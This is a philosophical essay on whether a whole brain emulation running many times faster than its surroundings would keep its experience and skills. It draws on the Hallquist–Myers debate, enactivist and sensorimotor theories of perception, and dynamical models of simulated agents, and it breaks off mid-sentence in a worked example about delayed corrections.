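# Sensorimotor coupling and accelerated minds: does a faster mind need a faster world?

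## What does it mean to run a mind faster than its surroundings?

Whole brain emulation, often called uploading, is a hypothetical technology for copying a mind into a computer. Engineers would scan a particular human brain in great detail, then build and run a computer model that reproduces the brain's processing. The running model is called an emulation. Nobody has done this with a human brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, examined what it would require. They list eleven levels of detail at which one might model a brain, from broad functional modules to the quantum behaviour of single molecules, and leave the choice among them to future research. By their definition, an emulation succeeds if it gives the same behaviour and results as the original, "possibly with a speed difference".

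That bracketed remark about speed is where the trouble starts. A living brain has a pace that its owner cannot change much. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, point out in arguing that software minds could think faster than we do, since anyone could move them to faster hardware. How much faster is a matter of one number. The speed-up factor, k, is how many times faster a mind's processes run than those of an ordinary human brain. Clock time is time as an ordinary clock beside the hardware measures it, and subjective time is clock time multiplied by k:

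subjective time = k × clock time

At k = 1,000, the emulation goes through 1,000 subjective hours for every hour on the clock. If someone started the program and came back an hour later, about 42 subjective days would have passed.

k can also be less than 1. In 2012 a computational neuroscientist reported needing about a minute of computer time to run 600 milliseconds of activity in one simplified neuron, which makes k about 0.01. A network of a thousand such cells took two weeks to get through a couple of seconds, and there k is roughly one six-hundred-thousandth. So nothing about software guarantees speed. The fast minds in this subject belong to an imagined future with much better hardware, and people in the debate speak of k in the thousands or even millions.

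Subjective time is only a count of processing, so we can't infer from it whether those 42 days would feel like 42 days. How long an experience feels while someone is having it is called its felt duration, and claims about that need a separate argument.

Whether the surroundings keep up matters when measuring the welfare of accelerated minds. A mind that has a thousand subjective hours in each clock hour would seem able to have a thousand times as much pleasure or suffering. But that estimate is wrong if the extra hours contain thinner experience, or none, because the world around the mind has not sped up too.

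On a common view, the brain produces experience and the world only supplies input, so the surroundings have very little bearing on experience. Enactivism is the family of views on which mind consists in an organism's active dealings with its environment, not in processes inside the head alone. Enactivists disagree about a good deal, but all of them face a serious question about what happens to a mind when the organism runs a thousand times faster than its environment.

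### Hallquist and Myers

Two bloggers argued about almost exactly this in July 2012, without the philosophical vocabulary. Chris Hallquist had written a short post defending the idea of uploading, which he described as slicing a preserved dead brain very thin, scanning the slices, and building a simulation of the whole. He referred readers to the roadmap and to Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper. PZ Myers, a biologist who had spent years preparing tiny zebrafish brains for the electron microscope, replied with some heat, mostly about the scanning. He wrote that even the best freezing methods preserve tissue excellently only within about five microns of the surface, and that ice crystals wreck it further in. That is an objection to making an emulation at all, whatever its speed.

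He did not think faster hardware could simply speed up the computations, and asked how anyone could do so "without disrupting the interactions between all of the subunits". Signals fade over different distances in different axons. Synapses fatigue, and they strengthen depending on when signals reach them. Some cells respond to phase differences, or how far the rhythm of one input lags behind another. The senses also depend on timing.

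Myers conflated two worries that need quite different answers, one about timing inside the brain and the other about timing between the brain and the world.

Timing inside the brain turns out to be no problem, provided everything in the model speeds up by the same factor. Suppose the program advances the model in steps, each standing for 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. Suppose also that a certain neuron fires only when spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) reach it from two other cells within one millisecond of each other. In the model that means within ten steps. Now run the program on a machine that takes 0.1 milliseconds of clock time over each step. The emulation keeps pace with a living brain, and k = 1. Move it to a machine that takes 0.1 microseconds over each step and k = 1,000. The two spikes are still ten steps apart, or eight, or thirty, exactly as before,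 and the neuron fires on the fast machine in just those cases where it fired on the slow one. In general

k = brain time per step ÷ clock time per step

and the clock time per step appears nowhere in the rule that takes the model from one state to the next. Fatigue, slow axons and timing-dependent learning all come along unharmed, because the rule handles them in steps.

Myers objected that the brain is full of non-linear processes, which don't all scale up in the same way. But a uniform speed-up doesn't require any of them to scale. One of his commenters made the same mistake, arguing that a nearly perfect simulation of a V-8 engine should blow up if you run it at 10,000 revolutions per minute, because the simulated oil could no longer protect the simulated bearings. Others replied that running a simulation ten times faster is different from simulating a faster engine. Inside the program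 the engine still turns at 1,000 revolutions per minute and the oil still protects the bearings. The results just arrive sooner, as when someone plays a film at ten times its normal speed. The commenter conceded. Another pointed out that a simulation runs as fast as the machine allows unless programmers deliberately slow it to real time.

I think that settles the question of internal timing, at least for anyone who grants that an emulation could have experiences. Someone who doubts that any computation has experiences will doubt it at k = 1 too.

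### Timing between the brain and the world

Uniform speeding works because every part of the model speeds up together. It fails where the program takes input from outside the model, and Myers wrote about this problem in the comments under his post. Unless someone also built a vastly speeded-up model of the universe, he wrote, the result would be "a simulation of brain running very fast in a sensory deprivation tank". He later added that you can set the simulation's time-scale however you like, but doing so spoils the inputs from outside it, and that a brain with no input or output at all would go insane.

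Suppose an emulated mind watches an ordinary room through a camera while a cup falls off a table. The fall takes about 0.4 seconds of clock time. At normal speed (k = 1), the program runs 4,000 steps before the cup lands. At k = 1,000, it runs four million, and the fall lasts nearly seven minutes of subjective time. The program follows the same rule in both runs, but its input differs because speeding up the hardware does not speed up the cup. One commenter met a small version of this problem in the 1980s, when he helped move an operating system to faster machines. Code that expects a disk to be ready after a fixed number of ticks can miss the disk's signal if the ticks get shorter but the disk does not speed up.

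The exchange raises three cases. In a mismatched world, the mind runs k times faster while its surroundings run at ordinary speed, as with the camera and the cup. In a matched world, the body and the events around it, real or simulated, also run k times faster. In the third case, the mind has no input at all, as in Myers's tank.

The people arguing with Myers had the matched world in mind all along. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term consequences of AI, gave the most exact version of the idea. If the brain model gets its inputs from a virtual environment, both can speed up by the same factor, and the same two programs on a faster computer give the same results sooner. He granted that such a mind could not deal with the outside world in real time, but said it could still exchange text, audio and video files with slower people. Another commenter thought the virtual world could be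 quite simple, and that classical mechanics should be enough to keep the emulated person sane unless you want to give them a physics laboratory. Someone else objected that a person's surroundings include other people, whose brains would also need simulating, so a world with company takes much more computation than one with only objects.

Hallquist replied that Myers had missed several pages of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which has sections on simulating the body and the environment. The environment simulator it describes takes in the simulated body's actions and sends sensory information back. An unsigned reply to Myers, *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* (2013), adds that an emulation would be unlikely to run at exactly the human rate, since most possible speeds are much slower or much faster. A virtual world running at the emulation's own pace would therefore be easier,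 and a mind connected directly to our world would find it very slow or very fast.

The two sides were closer than their tone suggests. Myers insisted that a brain needs a body and a world, and the defenders of uploading had never proposed to do without them. But they discussed this need almost entirely as a matter of keeping the emulation sane. Nobody offered evidence that a simulated world would contribute to experience whatever the real one does, so an emulation that stays sane and talks sensibly might still be missing something.

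### Coupling, and two ways of depending on it

What it might be missing has a name. Sensorimotor coupling is the continuing two-way influence in which action changes what is sensed and what is sensed changes action. Riding a bicycle is a good example. The rider leans, the view tilts and her sense of balance shifts, she corrects, and the correction changes the view again. Compare someone watching a film of a bicycle ride. Plenty of input reaches her, but nothing she does alters the ride. (She keeps a little coupling even so, since moving her eyes changes what she sees.)

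Coupling and speed can therefore vary independently. A video file that a fast mind plays at its own pace, as Shulman suggested, keeps up with the mind but isn't influenced by it. In a conversation with an ordinary person, each side influences the other, but a reply that takes five seconds of clock time takes 83 subjective minutes at k = 1,000. A matched virtual world is supposed to provide both a matching pace and two-way influence.

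It also matters whether experience depends on coupling causally or constitutively. The dependence is causal if coupling only helps to bring the experience about, and constitutive if coupling is part of what the experience is. A duet depends causally on the players' teachers, who need not be alive when it is performed. It depends constitutively on the second player, because if she stops, what remains is a solo.

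An experience can need something from moment to moment without that thing being part of it. A lamp needs the power station for as long as it is lit, but the power station is not part of the light, and a battery would do as well. If experience needs the world only in this way, then anything that delivers the right signals to the brain is enough, and the world itself is not required. If the world is instead part of experience, as the second player is part of a duet, then signals are not enough, and we have to ask whether a simulated world, or a real one running a thousand times too slowly for the mind, can fill that role.

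Two of Myers's commenters disagreed about this. One held that a consciousness like ours almost certainly needs a history of interaction with the world to arise, but that the brain stores the results, so the consciousness could continue for a while without further interaction, though he expected it to deteriorate before long. The other replied that consciousness makes sense only in terms of interactions over time, with brain states as perhaps a necessary part of it. On the first view, the problem for a fast mind in a slow world is keeping its consciousness from deteriorating. On the second, slowing the interactions a thousandfold may change the experience itself, because they are part of what its consciousness is.

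## What do enactive and sensorimotor theories say experience requires?

Philosophers had written about the idea that consciousness makes sense only as interaction over time long before Myers's commenters used it. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term "enaction" in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and enactivists have since split into camps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Enactivism* describes three of them. One grew directly out of the 1991 book and starts from living bodies. Another starts from perceivers' practical knowledge of their own senses. The most radical camp holds that basic experience requires neither this knowledge nor inner representations (brain states that stand for things in the world).

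All three treat perceiving as something an organism does over time, but they disagree about whether it requires a current exchange with the world, a history of such exchanges, or only an understanding of how the senses would respond if one moved. A fast mind in a slow world could keep its history and its understanding while its current exchanges became very slow, so how much of its perception it would lose depends on which of these perceiving requires.

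### Seeing as a skill

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë worked out the version based on practical knowledge. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they ask us to imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster has mixed up the cables, so the screens and dials make no sense. The engineers can still learn which lever turns the vessel and which light belongs to which sensor by pressing buttons, pulling levers and watching how the readings change.

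O'Regan and Noë think nothing in a nerve signal itself marks it as coming from the eye rather than the ear. Seeing differs from hearing in how the input changes when the perceiver moves. Turning the eyes shifts the image on the retina, and a blink wipes it out. Neither affects a sound, but turning the head changes the time lag between the two ears. These are sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensory input changes as the perceiver moves or acts. Some depend on the sense organ, as with the blink. Others depend on the object. For example, we see only the front of a jug, and its handle comes into view as we walk around it.

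Their best worked example is seeing a straight line. If you look at the middle of a long horizontal line, its image makes an arc across the curved back of your eye. If you then look at a point above the line, the image falls on a different arc, which would be bent if you flattened out the retina. The change in the visual cortex is even larger, because the centre of gaze takes up far more cortex than the edges of vision. A band of activity that was wide in the middle becomes a thin banana shape. On the usual view, the brain has to correct for all these changes if the line is to keep looking straight.

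O'Regan and Noë think no correction is needed. Suppose the eye slides along the line instead of off it. Every receptor that had line on it before the movement has line on it afterwards (they assume an infinitely long line), so the input stays the same. If s(p) is the input when the eye points at position p on the line, then for every step a along the line

s(p + a) = s(p)

A wavy line fails this test. The test works whatever code the brain uses. If a fixed scrambling g is applied to the signal between eye and brain, s(p + a) = s(p) still implies g(s(p + a)) = g(s(p)). A perceiver can therefore detect straightness by moving and registering what stays the same, without anything straight in the head.

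The equation compares two positions of the eye and does not include the time the eye takes to move between them.

On this account, seeing is exercising mastery of such rules. Mastery is know-how, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and most people couldn't state the rules they have mastered. To be aware of what she sees, a person must also use it in thinking, planning or speech. A driver deep in conversation, for example, steers correctly by the car in front but doesn't notice that it is red until she uses the color in one of these ways.

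### The evidence, and what it supports

Much of the support comes from people for whom the rules linking movement to sensory input suddenly change. *Précis of Action in Perception* (Noë, 2006), a summary of Noë's book, describes experiments in which people wore lenses that swapped left and right or bent the light in other ways. Reversing lenses partly disrupted people's sight rather than simply flipping what they saw. One of the psychologist Ivo Kohler's subjects reported walls that slanted down to the road, a truck that bent as he followed it with his eyes, and "jellylike people". The light reaching his retina was still orderly, but his movements no longer changed the input in the ways he was used to.

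Wearers of reversing lenses recovered in stages. At first, a hand on the left looked as if it were on the right but still felt as if it were on the left. Then touch and hearing shifted to match vision. Finally, if the wearers actively explored their surroundings, things on the left looked as if they were on the left again. The confusion returned when they took the lenses off. Noë calls the confused state experiential blindness, though he grants that it is partial, since a wearer can still tell whether the lights are on.

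He also describes people born blind with cataracts who had surgery as adults. When the bandages came off, one of them saw only a blur, and realised it was the surgeon's face when the surgeon spoke. Noë concedes that the blur may instead come from a visual system that developed badly over decades without use. The lens wearers had healthy visual systems, so his case rests mainly on them.

One device for blind people uses a camera to drive 400 small vibrators against the skin of the wearer's back. When an object seemed to come at one user, he stepped back and raised his arms in front of him, although the vibrations were behind him. O'Regan and Noë count this as a limited kind of seeing, because the vibrations change with the wearer's movements in some of the ways a visual image does. The device's inventor, Paul Bach-y-Rita, preferred to put "see" in quotation marks. His users felt nothing when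 he showed them pictures of people they loved.

These findings make a good case that perception depends on a regular relation between movement and input, but they don't show that the relation is part of the experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Action-based Theories of Perception*, sensorimotor theories share the claim that perceivers must be able to predict how their own actions will affect their senses. Something can be necessary for experience and still be only a cause of it, as a power station is for a lamp's light. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick made this point in a commentary on O'Regan and Noë's paper. He agreed that movement matters a great deal to vision, but saw no reason to conclude that vision is nothing more than skilled interaction, or that the brain builds no representations.

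### Does the world have to be there now?

O'Regan and Noë gave two answers in the same publication, and the stricter one is in the main paper. There they argue that an animal sees only while it is exploring its environment and using its mastery of how its sensations change as it moves. They compare seeing to dancing with a partner. The dancer's brain activity is necessary for the dance but isn't enough for it, because the partner's pushes and responses are also part of the dancing. The same brain state could therefore belong to two different experiences, as the same posture can occur in two different dances. In another paper from the same year, *What it is like to see*, they describe experience as consisting in a "give-and-take" between perceiver and environment.

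When their critics brought up paralysis and dreams, O'Regan and Noë conceded that experience doesn't require action, only knowledge of how movement would change the sensory input. On their view, a paralysed person can see, provided she once had some control over what reached her eyes. They were also "happy to accept" that brain activity is enough to produce the experiences in a dream.

This is hard to reconcile with the main paper, where they agree with colleagues that no neural state is sufficient for experience. The dance comparison was also about experience, so the reply looks like a retreat even if one says that seeing needs the world while dream experience does not. They still make a constitutive claim, but they now say that knowledge constitutes experience, and they allow that this knowledge may reside in the brain. In his own summary, Noë similarly says that perceiving consists in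 having sensorimotor knowledge. He contrasts this with a boxer's training, which helps to produce a good left hook but is not part of it.

Movement still matters on this account. In an experiment by Tatjana Nazir and O'Regan, people learned to tell apart three unfamiliar symbols that looked like Chinese characters. A computer tracked their gaze and removed the symbol as soon as their eyes moved. They needed hundreds of trials, and afterwards they often failed to recognise the same symbols half a degree from where they had learned them. O'Regan and Noë describe seeing without eye movements as an exception that depends on skills acquired by moving the eyes.

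On the revised account, experience needs a grasp of how input would change, and that grasp normally comes from a history of coupling. A faithful emulation would inherit both from the person whose brain it copies. O'Regan and Noë say that a robot would have experiences if it had rich enough sensorimotor mastery and used it in planning and acting. But when the philosopher Ned Block suggested that their theory implied that a laptop programmed with a few simple contingencies would have visual experience, they answered that programming is not know-how, and that it is difficult to see how a machine without a body could have any know-how.

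### What the sensorimotor account implies about speed

None of these requirements specifies a duration in milliseconds. O'Regan and Noë also reject one natural way of inferring felt timing from brain timing. They argue that two things can seem simultaneous without any simultaneous events in the brain, just as a scene can look three-dimensional without a three-dimensional model in the head. They explain the unity of experience in time by saying that experience is an activity we are engaged in now. Anyone who accepts this has a further reason not to infer felt duration from subjective time.

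Timing matters in these theories as a relation between perceiver and world. Sensorimotor theorists say that the feeling of driving a Porsche consists in how the car accelerates under the pedal, how it takes corners, how smoothly the gears change, and how confidently the driver commands all this. A tank responds differently and so feels different. If the car takes a second to pick up speed, a driver whose mind runs 1,000 times faster than normal (k = 1,000) waits nearly 17 subjective minutes. The car performs the same by the clock, but the driver would hardly have the feeling of driving a Porsche.

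Their reply to critics makes the point more general by comparing seeing a book in front of you with knowing that there is a book in the next room. They name two differences. When you see the book, the slightest movement of your eyes or head changes the input, which they call bodiliness. If the book moves suddenly, it automatically draws your attention, which they call grabbiness. Together these features give perception its sense of presence.

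Bodiliness and grabbiness would both weaken in a mismatched world. A half-second turn of the head would take more than eight subjective minutes. The cup's fall would take nearly seven, so it would hardly seem sudden. To the fast mind, the book on the table would be a little more like the book next door. O'Regan and Noë do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their account if these properties depend on the mind's own pace.

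The experience of Kohler's lens wearers suggests that some of the loss might be temporary. O'Regan and Noë say that mastery makes sense only relative to a system's purposes in its usual setting. For example, a missile guidance system that tracks aircraft perfectly would have to work quite differently as a fairground ride. An emulation would arrive with skills fitted to human speeds and might then learn the new timings, as the lens wearers learned the new directions. But they recovered fully only by acting, and acting would be very slow relative to the emulation's thinking. Learning to expect the delays also wouldn't make the cup's fall seem abrupt.

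### Experience as the activity of a living body

The tradition that began with *The Embodied Mind* holds that experience requires more than know-how. Varela had earlier worked with the biologist Humberto Maturana on autopoiesis, the process by which a living system keeps producing itself. In a cell, for example, the membrane holds the chemicals together and the chemicals rebuild the membrane. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, give a general definition of this arrangement, which they call operational closure. Each process in the system depends partly on other processes in the same system, though an organism still needs matter and energy from outside. Its processes are also precarious, meaning that they run down unless they keep supporting one another.

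A living thing regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to keep itself going, so what it meets there is good or bad for it. Di Paolo and colleagues call this sense-making and treat it as the defining property of a cognitive system. Coupling, or two-way influence, is not enough, since a thermostat and a room also influence each other. An organism also builds, maintains and adjusts its own loops of sensing and acting.

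On this kind of enactivism, experience requires an ongoing exchange between an organism and its surroundings. An organism dies if it stops exchanging matter and energy with them, and Di Paolo and colleagues describe sense-making as something the organism does as it continues to interact with the world. Its past also matters, because earlier encounters shape its habits of perceiving and moving.

Enactivists in this line also make a constitutive claim, that neural, bodily and worldly processes together make up experience, according to Loughlin's thesis *Extended Mind, Extended Conscious Mind, Enactivism*. They also let the boundary of the organism shift. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of some insects and spiders that breathe underwater from an air bubble trapped in their abdominal hairs, where the bubble becomes part of the organism's self-sustaining network.

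Di Paolo and colleagues write that if a designer has fully specified a system, and the system cannot rebuild itself by its own actions, it can only follow its design, however lifelike its behaviour. That seems to describe an emulation at k = 1 as well as at k = 1,000. An emulation depends on electricity much as a leaf depends on the sun, but the leaf makes its own chlorophyll, while the emulation does not make its own chips. A stronger defence of the emulation is that Di Paolo and colleagues, following Varela, allow self-generated identities at several levels. Later work in the same tradition describes cycles of sensing and acting, and of social life, on top of metabolism. Perhaps an emulation could sustain itself at one of those levels without being alive at the metabolic level. That is a guess about where the theory could go, and the theory's emphasis on living bodies counts against it.

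The closest thing to a claim about speed is the encyclopedia's remark that an organism makes many adjustments at once, each responsive to "particular speeds and rhythms". The point is that an organism must respond to threats in time, as when a body corrects a fall in oxygen before the fall kills it. The speeds required depend on the organism's chemistry and surroundings, and nothing suggests that one rate is right for all living things. If every process in the body and its surroundings ran k times faster, the correction would still come in time.

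Speeding up only the brain is a stranger proposal on this view, because the brain's processes are only part of the mind. With a fast brain in an ordinary living body, k would describe only that part. The body would still get hungry at its usual rate. At k = 1,000, someone who eats every five hours would go about seven subjective months between meals. The brain would have plenty of time to respond to the body's needs, but those needs would arise so rarely that much less would matter to it in each subjective hour.

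### Interaction without inner content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their position radical enactivism, think O'Regan and Noë kept too much of the older view that the brain stores information about the world. If perceiving rests on knowledge, the perceiver seems to need somewhere to store it, which leads back to that view. As Loughlin explains, Hutto and Myin distinguish two things that people call information. The rings of a tree vary reliably with its age, so we can use them to estimate it. But the rings cannot be true or false, as a state with content, such as a belief, can be. Hutto and Myin argue that nobody has explained scientifically how the first kind of information turns into the second. They conclude that content arrives only with language and social practice, and that simpler minds respond to their surroundings without representing them.

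They propose instead that we should understand most of what humans do through "dynamically unfolding, situated embodied interactions" with what the world offers. In their account, a history of interaction plays the role that knowledge plays for O'Regan and Noë. Past encounters dispose the organism to respond in certain ways without leaving a description of those encounters inside it.

It is less clear whether radical enactivists think experience stops when interaction does. Their claim about how best to understand what people do is a claim about explanation. Someone could hold that we can't understand dreaming without the dreamer's past dealings with the world, and also that nothing outside the dreamer's body is part of the dream. The stronger, constitutive reading comes from Loughlin's summary of enactivism in general, which treats processes in the world as part of what makes up experience.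 On that reading, current interaction is essential, because radical enactivism posits no stored knowledge that could replace it.

Neither reading requires a particular absolute speed. But a faster brain speeds up only its own side of the interaction. The emulation can run more steps while the cup falls, but the cup still falls only once. If experience consists in the interaction, the extra steps may add very little experience.

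The view that the environment can be part of the mind doesn't by itself imply that experience depends on the environment. The philosopher Andy Clark, who helped originate the "extended mind" thesis, describes an accountant who works through long columns of figures by scribbling intermediate results on a pad. He counts the pad as part of her thinking because of the job it does in handling information, and says that a quite different device could do the same job. But he holds that consciousness stays in the head. On Clark's view, an ordinary pencil would slow a speeded-up accountant's calculation without affecting her consciousness. Loughlin argues that Clark's position and radical enactivism cannot be reconciled, because Clark cares about the body only for its part in processing information. This difference also matters for the matched world. A simulated body can do the information-processing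 work of a real one, but a radical enactivist could deny that doing this work amounts to having a body in a world.

### Predictions for the three cases

Only one cell of the table draws on a conclusion the authors reached, and even that conclusion was about people. The other entries, marked "inferred", apply each position to cases the passages above do not cover.

| Position | Mismatched world | Matched world | No input |
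|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor theory | Inferred: perception falters, as with new lenses, and things feel less present. Practice may restore some of the skill. | Inferred: no loss. O'Regan and Noë hold that the same mastery brings the same experience, and speed does not alter the rules. | Stated for dreamers and paralysed people: experience can continue on knowledge gained earlier. Inferred for an emulation: the same, if it has inherited that knowledge. |
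| Life-based enactivism | Inferred: an emulation probably has no experience at any speed. A living body with a faster brain keeps its experience, but less matters to it in each subjective hour. | Inferred: no loss if a whole living body speeds up with its surroundings. An emulation still fails, unless simulated self-production counts as the real thing. | Inferred: a living body goes on regulating its breathing and chemistry, so some experience may remain. An emulation has no such activity to fall back on. |
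| Radical enactivism | Inferred: experience keeps to the pace of the interaction, so the extra subjective hours add little. | Inferred: no loss from speed, provided that dealings with simulated things count as interaction with a world. | Inferred, and the least certain entry: on the constitutive reading experience stops or fades. On the explanatory reading it could continue. |

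## What changes when the mind speeds up and the world does not?

Part of this problem needs no theory of experience. Whatever consciousness turns out to be, we can ask whether a mind that speeds up alone has the same exchange with its surroundings, only sooner, or a different exchange. Two equations are enough to answer that:

da/dt = F(a, s(e))

de/dt = G(e, m(a))

Here a is the state of the agent's brain at an instant, meaning all the numbers needed to describe it, such as the voltage of each cell and the strength of each synapse. The state of everything else is e, which includes the body because the arms and eyes keep their old pace in a mismatched world. The left-hand sides, da/dt and de/dt, are the rates at which the two states change in clock time. The sensory signal reaching the brain is s(e), and the command going out to the muscles is m(a). F gives the brain's rate of change from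 its current state and the current signal. G does the same for the body and world, covering both how an arm responds to a command and how a cup falls.

The equations represent sensorimotor coupling because each rule includes an input from the other side. Without m(a) in the second equation, the agent could sense its environment but not affect it, like someone watching a film. It would receive no sensory input, as in Myers's sensory deprivation tank, if s(e) were removed from the first equation.

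In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), the computer scientist Randall Beer treats brain, body and environment as one coupled system. He identifies an agent's behaviour with the trajectory of that whole system, the path its combined state takes over time. So we need to check what speeding up the mind does to that path.

### Speeding up both sides, or only one

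Suppose a(t) and e(t) describe one ordinary afternoon. Now multiply both rules by k:

da/dt = kF(a, s(e)) and de/dt = kG(e, m(a))

Then a(kt) and e(kt) solve the new equations, because a(kt) changes k times as fast as a did at the corresponding moment of the original afternoon. That rate is kF, as the new equation for a requires, and the same reasoning applies to e. The brain and the world pass through the same states in the same order. At k = 1,000, a four-hour afternoon takes 14.4 seconds and is otherwise unchanged.

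The result holds only if everything that affects the pair speeds up by the same factor. If the virtual room has a telephone with an ordinary person on the other end, that person is part of e, but multiplying G does not speed them up, so the trajectory changes as soon as the phone rings.

For the mismatched world, multiply F alone:

da/dt = kF(a, s(e)) and de/dt = G(e, m(a))

It helps to rewrite this in subjective time, T = kt:

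da/dT = F(a, s(e)) and de/dT = G(e, m(a)) / k

When time is measured on the mind's own clock, the brain's rule keeps its original form and the world's rate of change is divided by k. A mind running k times faster in an ordinary world therefore goes through exactly the same states as an ordinary mind in a world (and a body) running k times slower. No choice of time units removes the k. The sensory signal changes more slowly per step of thought, so the brain responds differently and sends different commands, and its history drifts away from that of an ordinary mind in an ordinary world.

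### A nearly frozen world

As k grows, G/k shrinks towards zero. Over any fixed stretch of subjective time, the surroundings hardly change, and the brain in effect runs on a constant signal:

da/dT = F(a, constant)

What happens next depends on F. Some systems settle into an equilibrium, a state that no longer changes. Such a mind would stay in that state until the world had changed enough to shift the equilibrium, and then follow it. Other systems never settle but cycle or wander without repeating, and a mind of that kind would keep changing by its own dynamics while the world stayed effectively fixed. A human brain is presumably of the second kind, since people go on thinking in a quiet room. It would still send commands to the muscles, but an arm a thousand times too slow to follow them would respond only to something like their average.

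Researchers already treat the world as frozen in some calculations. Because the full system is hard to analyse, Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, hold an agent's sensory input fixed, work out where its internal state would end up, and repeat this for many inputs. For a very fast mind, the assumption of fixed input becomes nearly true.

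### An agent that needs its lag

Beer's agent comes closest to a test of a faster brain in an unchanged world. It is a simulated disc that slides left and right while objects fall towards it at a fixed speed. Its seven distance sensors each feed one sensory neuron, and the sensory neurons connect through five interneurons to two motor neurons. Beer used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best-performing networks, to find one that would catch circles and avoid diamonds. After 80 generations, the best agent averaged about 97% on 10,000 random trials.

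Beer's agent tells falling circles from diamonds by moving. It centres the object, then sweeps back and forth underneath. Its sweeps shrink until it stops below a circle, while it moves off to one side of a diamond. Beer thinks that, with seven coarse sensors, it would be quite hard to tell the shapes apart from a still snapshot early in the fall.

When Beer mathematically froze an object in place and let the network run, the network's state always settled into an equilibrium. In a normal trial it never had time to settle, because the object and the agent both kept moving and the equilibrium kept shifting. The network lagged behind the equilibrium, which Beer calls "neuronal inertia". This lag is useful because it carries the agent past the midline before the network can respond to what the sensors now register, and the overshoot produces the sweeps.

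Each neuron in the network has a time constant, which sets how slowly it responds. Dividing every time constant by k is the same as multiplying F by k. Beer reduced only the interneurons' time constants, leaving the sensory neurons, the body and the falling objects as they were. The agent's ability to tell circles from diamonds dropped sharply, though Beer gives no figures.

This is good evidence that speeding up only one side can ruin a skill. It is weaker evidence that fast minds would do badly in general, because evolution had tuned this network to a single pace and it could not learn. A second round of evolution with faster neurons might well have produced another solution, perhaps by creating the lag in a different way. Humans can also adapt far more than a network of 14 neurons can.

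In another experiment, Beer swapped a circle for a diamond at different moments during the fall and recorded the agent's final response. The response flipped back and forth depending on when the swap happened, and it stayed sensitive to the swap until very late. He concludes that the decision is spread over the whole interaction, and that it makes little sense to say the agent has decided before it has acted. If so, a faster brain would not decide much sooner, because much of the decision depends on the object's approach and the agent's own sweeps, which don't speed up with the neurons.

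*GG-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a similar fit in an imaginary animal, the tetrapus, which feeds with one tentacle resting in a hole. When it smells a predator, it pulls itself toward the hole. It doesn't need to remember where the hole is, because the tentacle is already there. According to the paper, such internal processes work only when coupled to the right type of environment. Pace is plausibly part of what makes an environment the right type.

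### Which sensorimotor contingencies survive?

O'Regan and Noë's equation for a straight line does not include time, but a skill that fails when neurons get faster does depend on time. Buhrmann and colleagues explain how both can count as sensorimotor contingencies. They say people have used the term for several different things, and they distinguish four meanings.

The sensorimotor environment is the set of sensory changes that every possible movement would produce, regardless of who makes it or why. Finding it means cutting the link from brain to muscle and treating the motor command m as something an experimenter could set at will, which gives a relation between movement and sensation, in the simplest case s = g(m). The straight line belongs to the sensorimotor environment. The sensorimotor habitat is the set of paths an agent with a particular brain actually takes once the link is restored.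 A sensorimotor coordination is a reliable pattern within the habitat that helps the agent do something. A sensorimotor strategy is a preferred way of organising such patterns, judged by a standard such as speed or accuracy.

Their example is feeling how soft a sponge is. For anyone with fingers, pressure on the fingertips rises as the grip closes, and this relation is part of the sensorimotor environment. A person might squeeze until the sponge resists, let go and squeeze again, a rhythm that can't be deduced from that relation. If she judges softness by how far her fingers travelled, the rhythm is a coordination. A worker sorting thousands of sponges would also need a strategy, for example for deciding whether a second squeeze is worth the time.

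Buhrmann and colleagues do not discuss accelerated minds, but their definitions make the consequences fairly easy to work out.

| Kind | Depends on the brain's own activity? | Inferred effect of speeding up the mind alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor environment | No | None. Closing the grip still raises the pressure. |
| Sensorimotor habitat | Yes | It changes, because the brain now responds before the hand has moved far. |
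| Sensorimotor coordination | Yes | Patterns that rely on rhythm or duration may fail, or need retuning. |
| Sensorimotor strategy | Yes | Thinking becomes cheap and moving expensive, so the best mix of patterns shifts. |

The contingencies may be partly lost. A fast mind keeps all the facts about how its senses would respond to movement, but it may lose the patterns through which it uses those facts.

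Buhrmann and colleagues' own simulated agent is simpler than Beer's, with one distance sensor, one interneuron and one motor neuron. It has to approach narrow humps and avoid wide ones. For any fixed input, the network moves towards one of two steady speeds, about 0.6 in one direction or 0.2 in the other. Neither is zero, so the agent can stay near the top of a narrow hump only by moving back and forth. It never reaches either steady speed, because as it approaches one, its own movement changes the input and the network shifts towards the other. This oscillation depends on both the agent and its environment, so Buhrmann and colleagues could not work it out from the network alone. With much faster neurons, the network would reach each steady speed almost at once. They did not simulate that case, and without doing so it is hard to tell whether the agent would still hover near the hump.

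Buhrmann and colleagues also found nothing inside the network that represents the contingencies it exploits, and they suggest that mastery may be a matter of well-shaped tendencies. If a person's sensorimotor know-how is stored in her head, a fast emulation of her brain inherits all of it. If it consists partly in how her brain, body and world interact, then copying the brain and running it at k = 1,000 copies only part of the skill. Buhrmann and colleagues allow that some retuning is minor, such as changing the period of an oscillation. Stretching a one-second squeeze to nearly 17 subjective minutes also changes a period, but it's hard to believe that this change would be minor.

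### Late corrections

Delay causes a different kind of trouble, and simple arithmetic shows it. The example below is an invented illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Let x be the gap between a hand and a cup, and suppose the mind keeps moving the hand so as to close the gap. The signal takes time to travel through the body and the hand takes time to respond, so each correction fits the gap as it was d seconds earlier:

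dx/dt = −g x(t − d)

The number g is how strongly the mind corrects. At g = 2 per second, it closes the gap at a speed of twice the gap's size each second. Without any delay, every positive g works, and a larger one just works faster. With a delay, the gap closes only if

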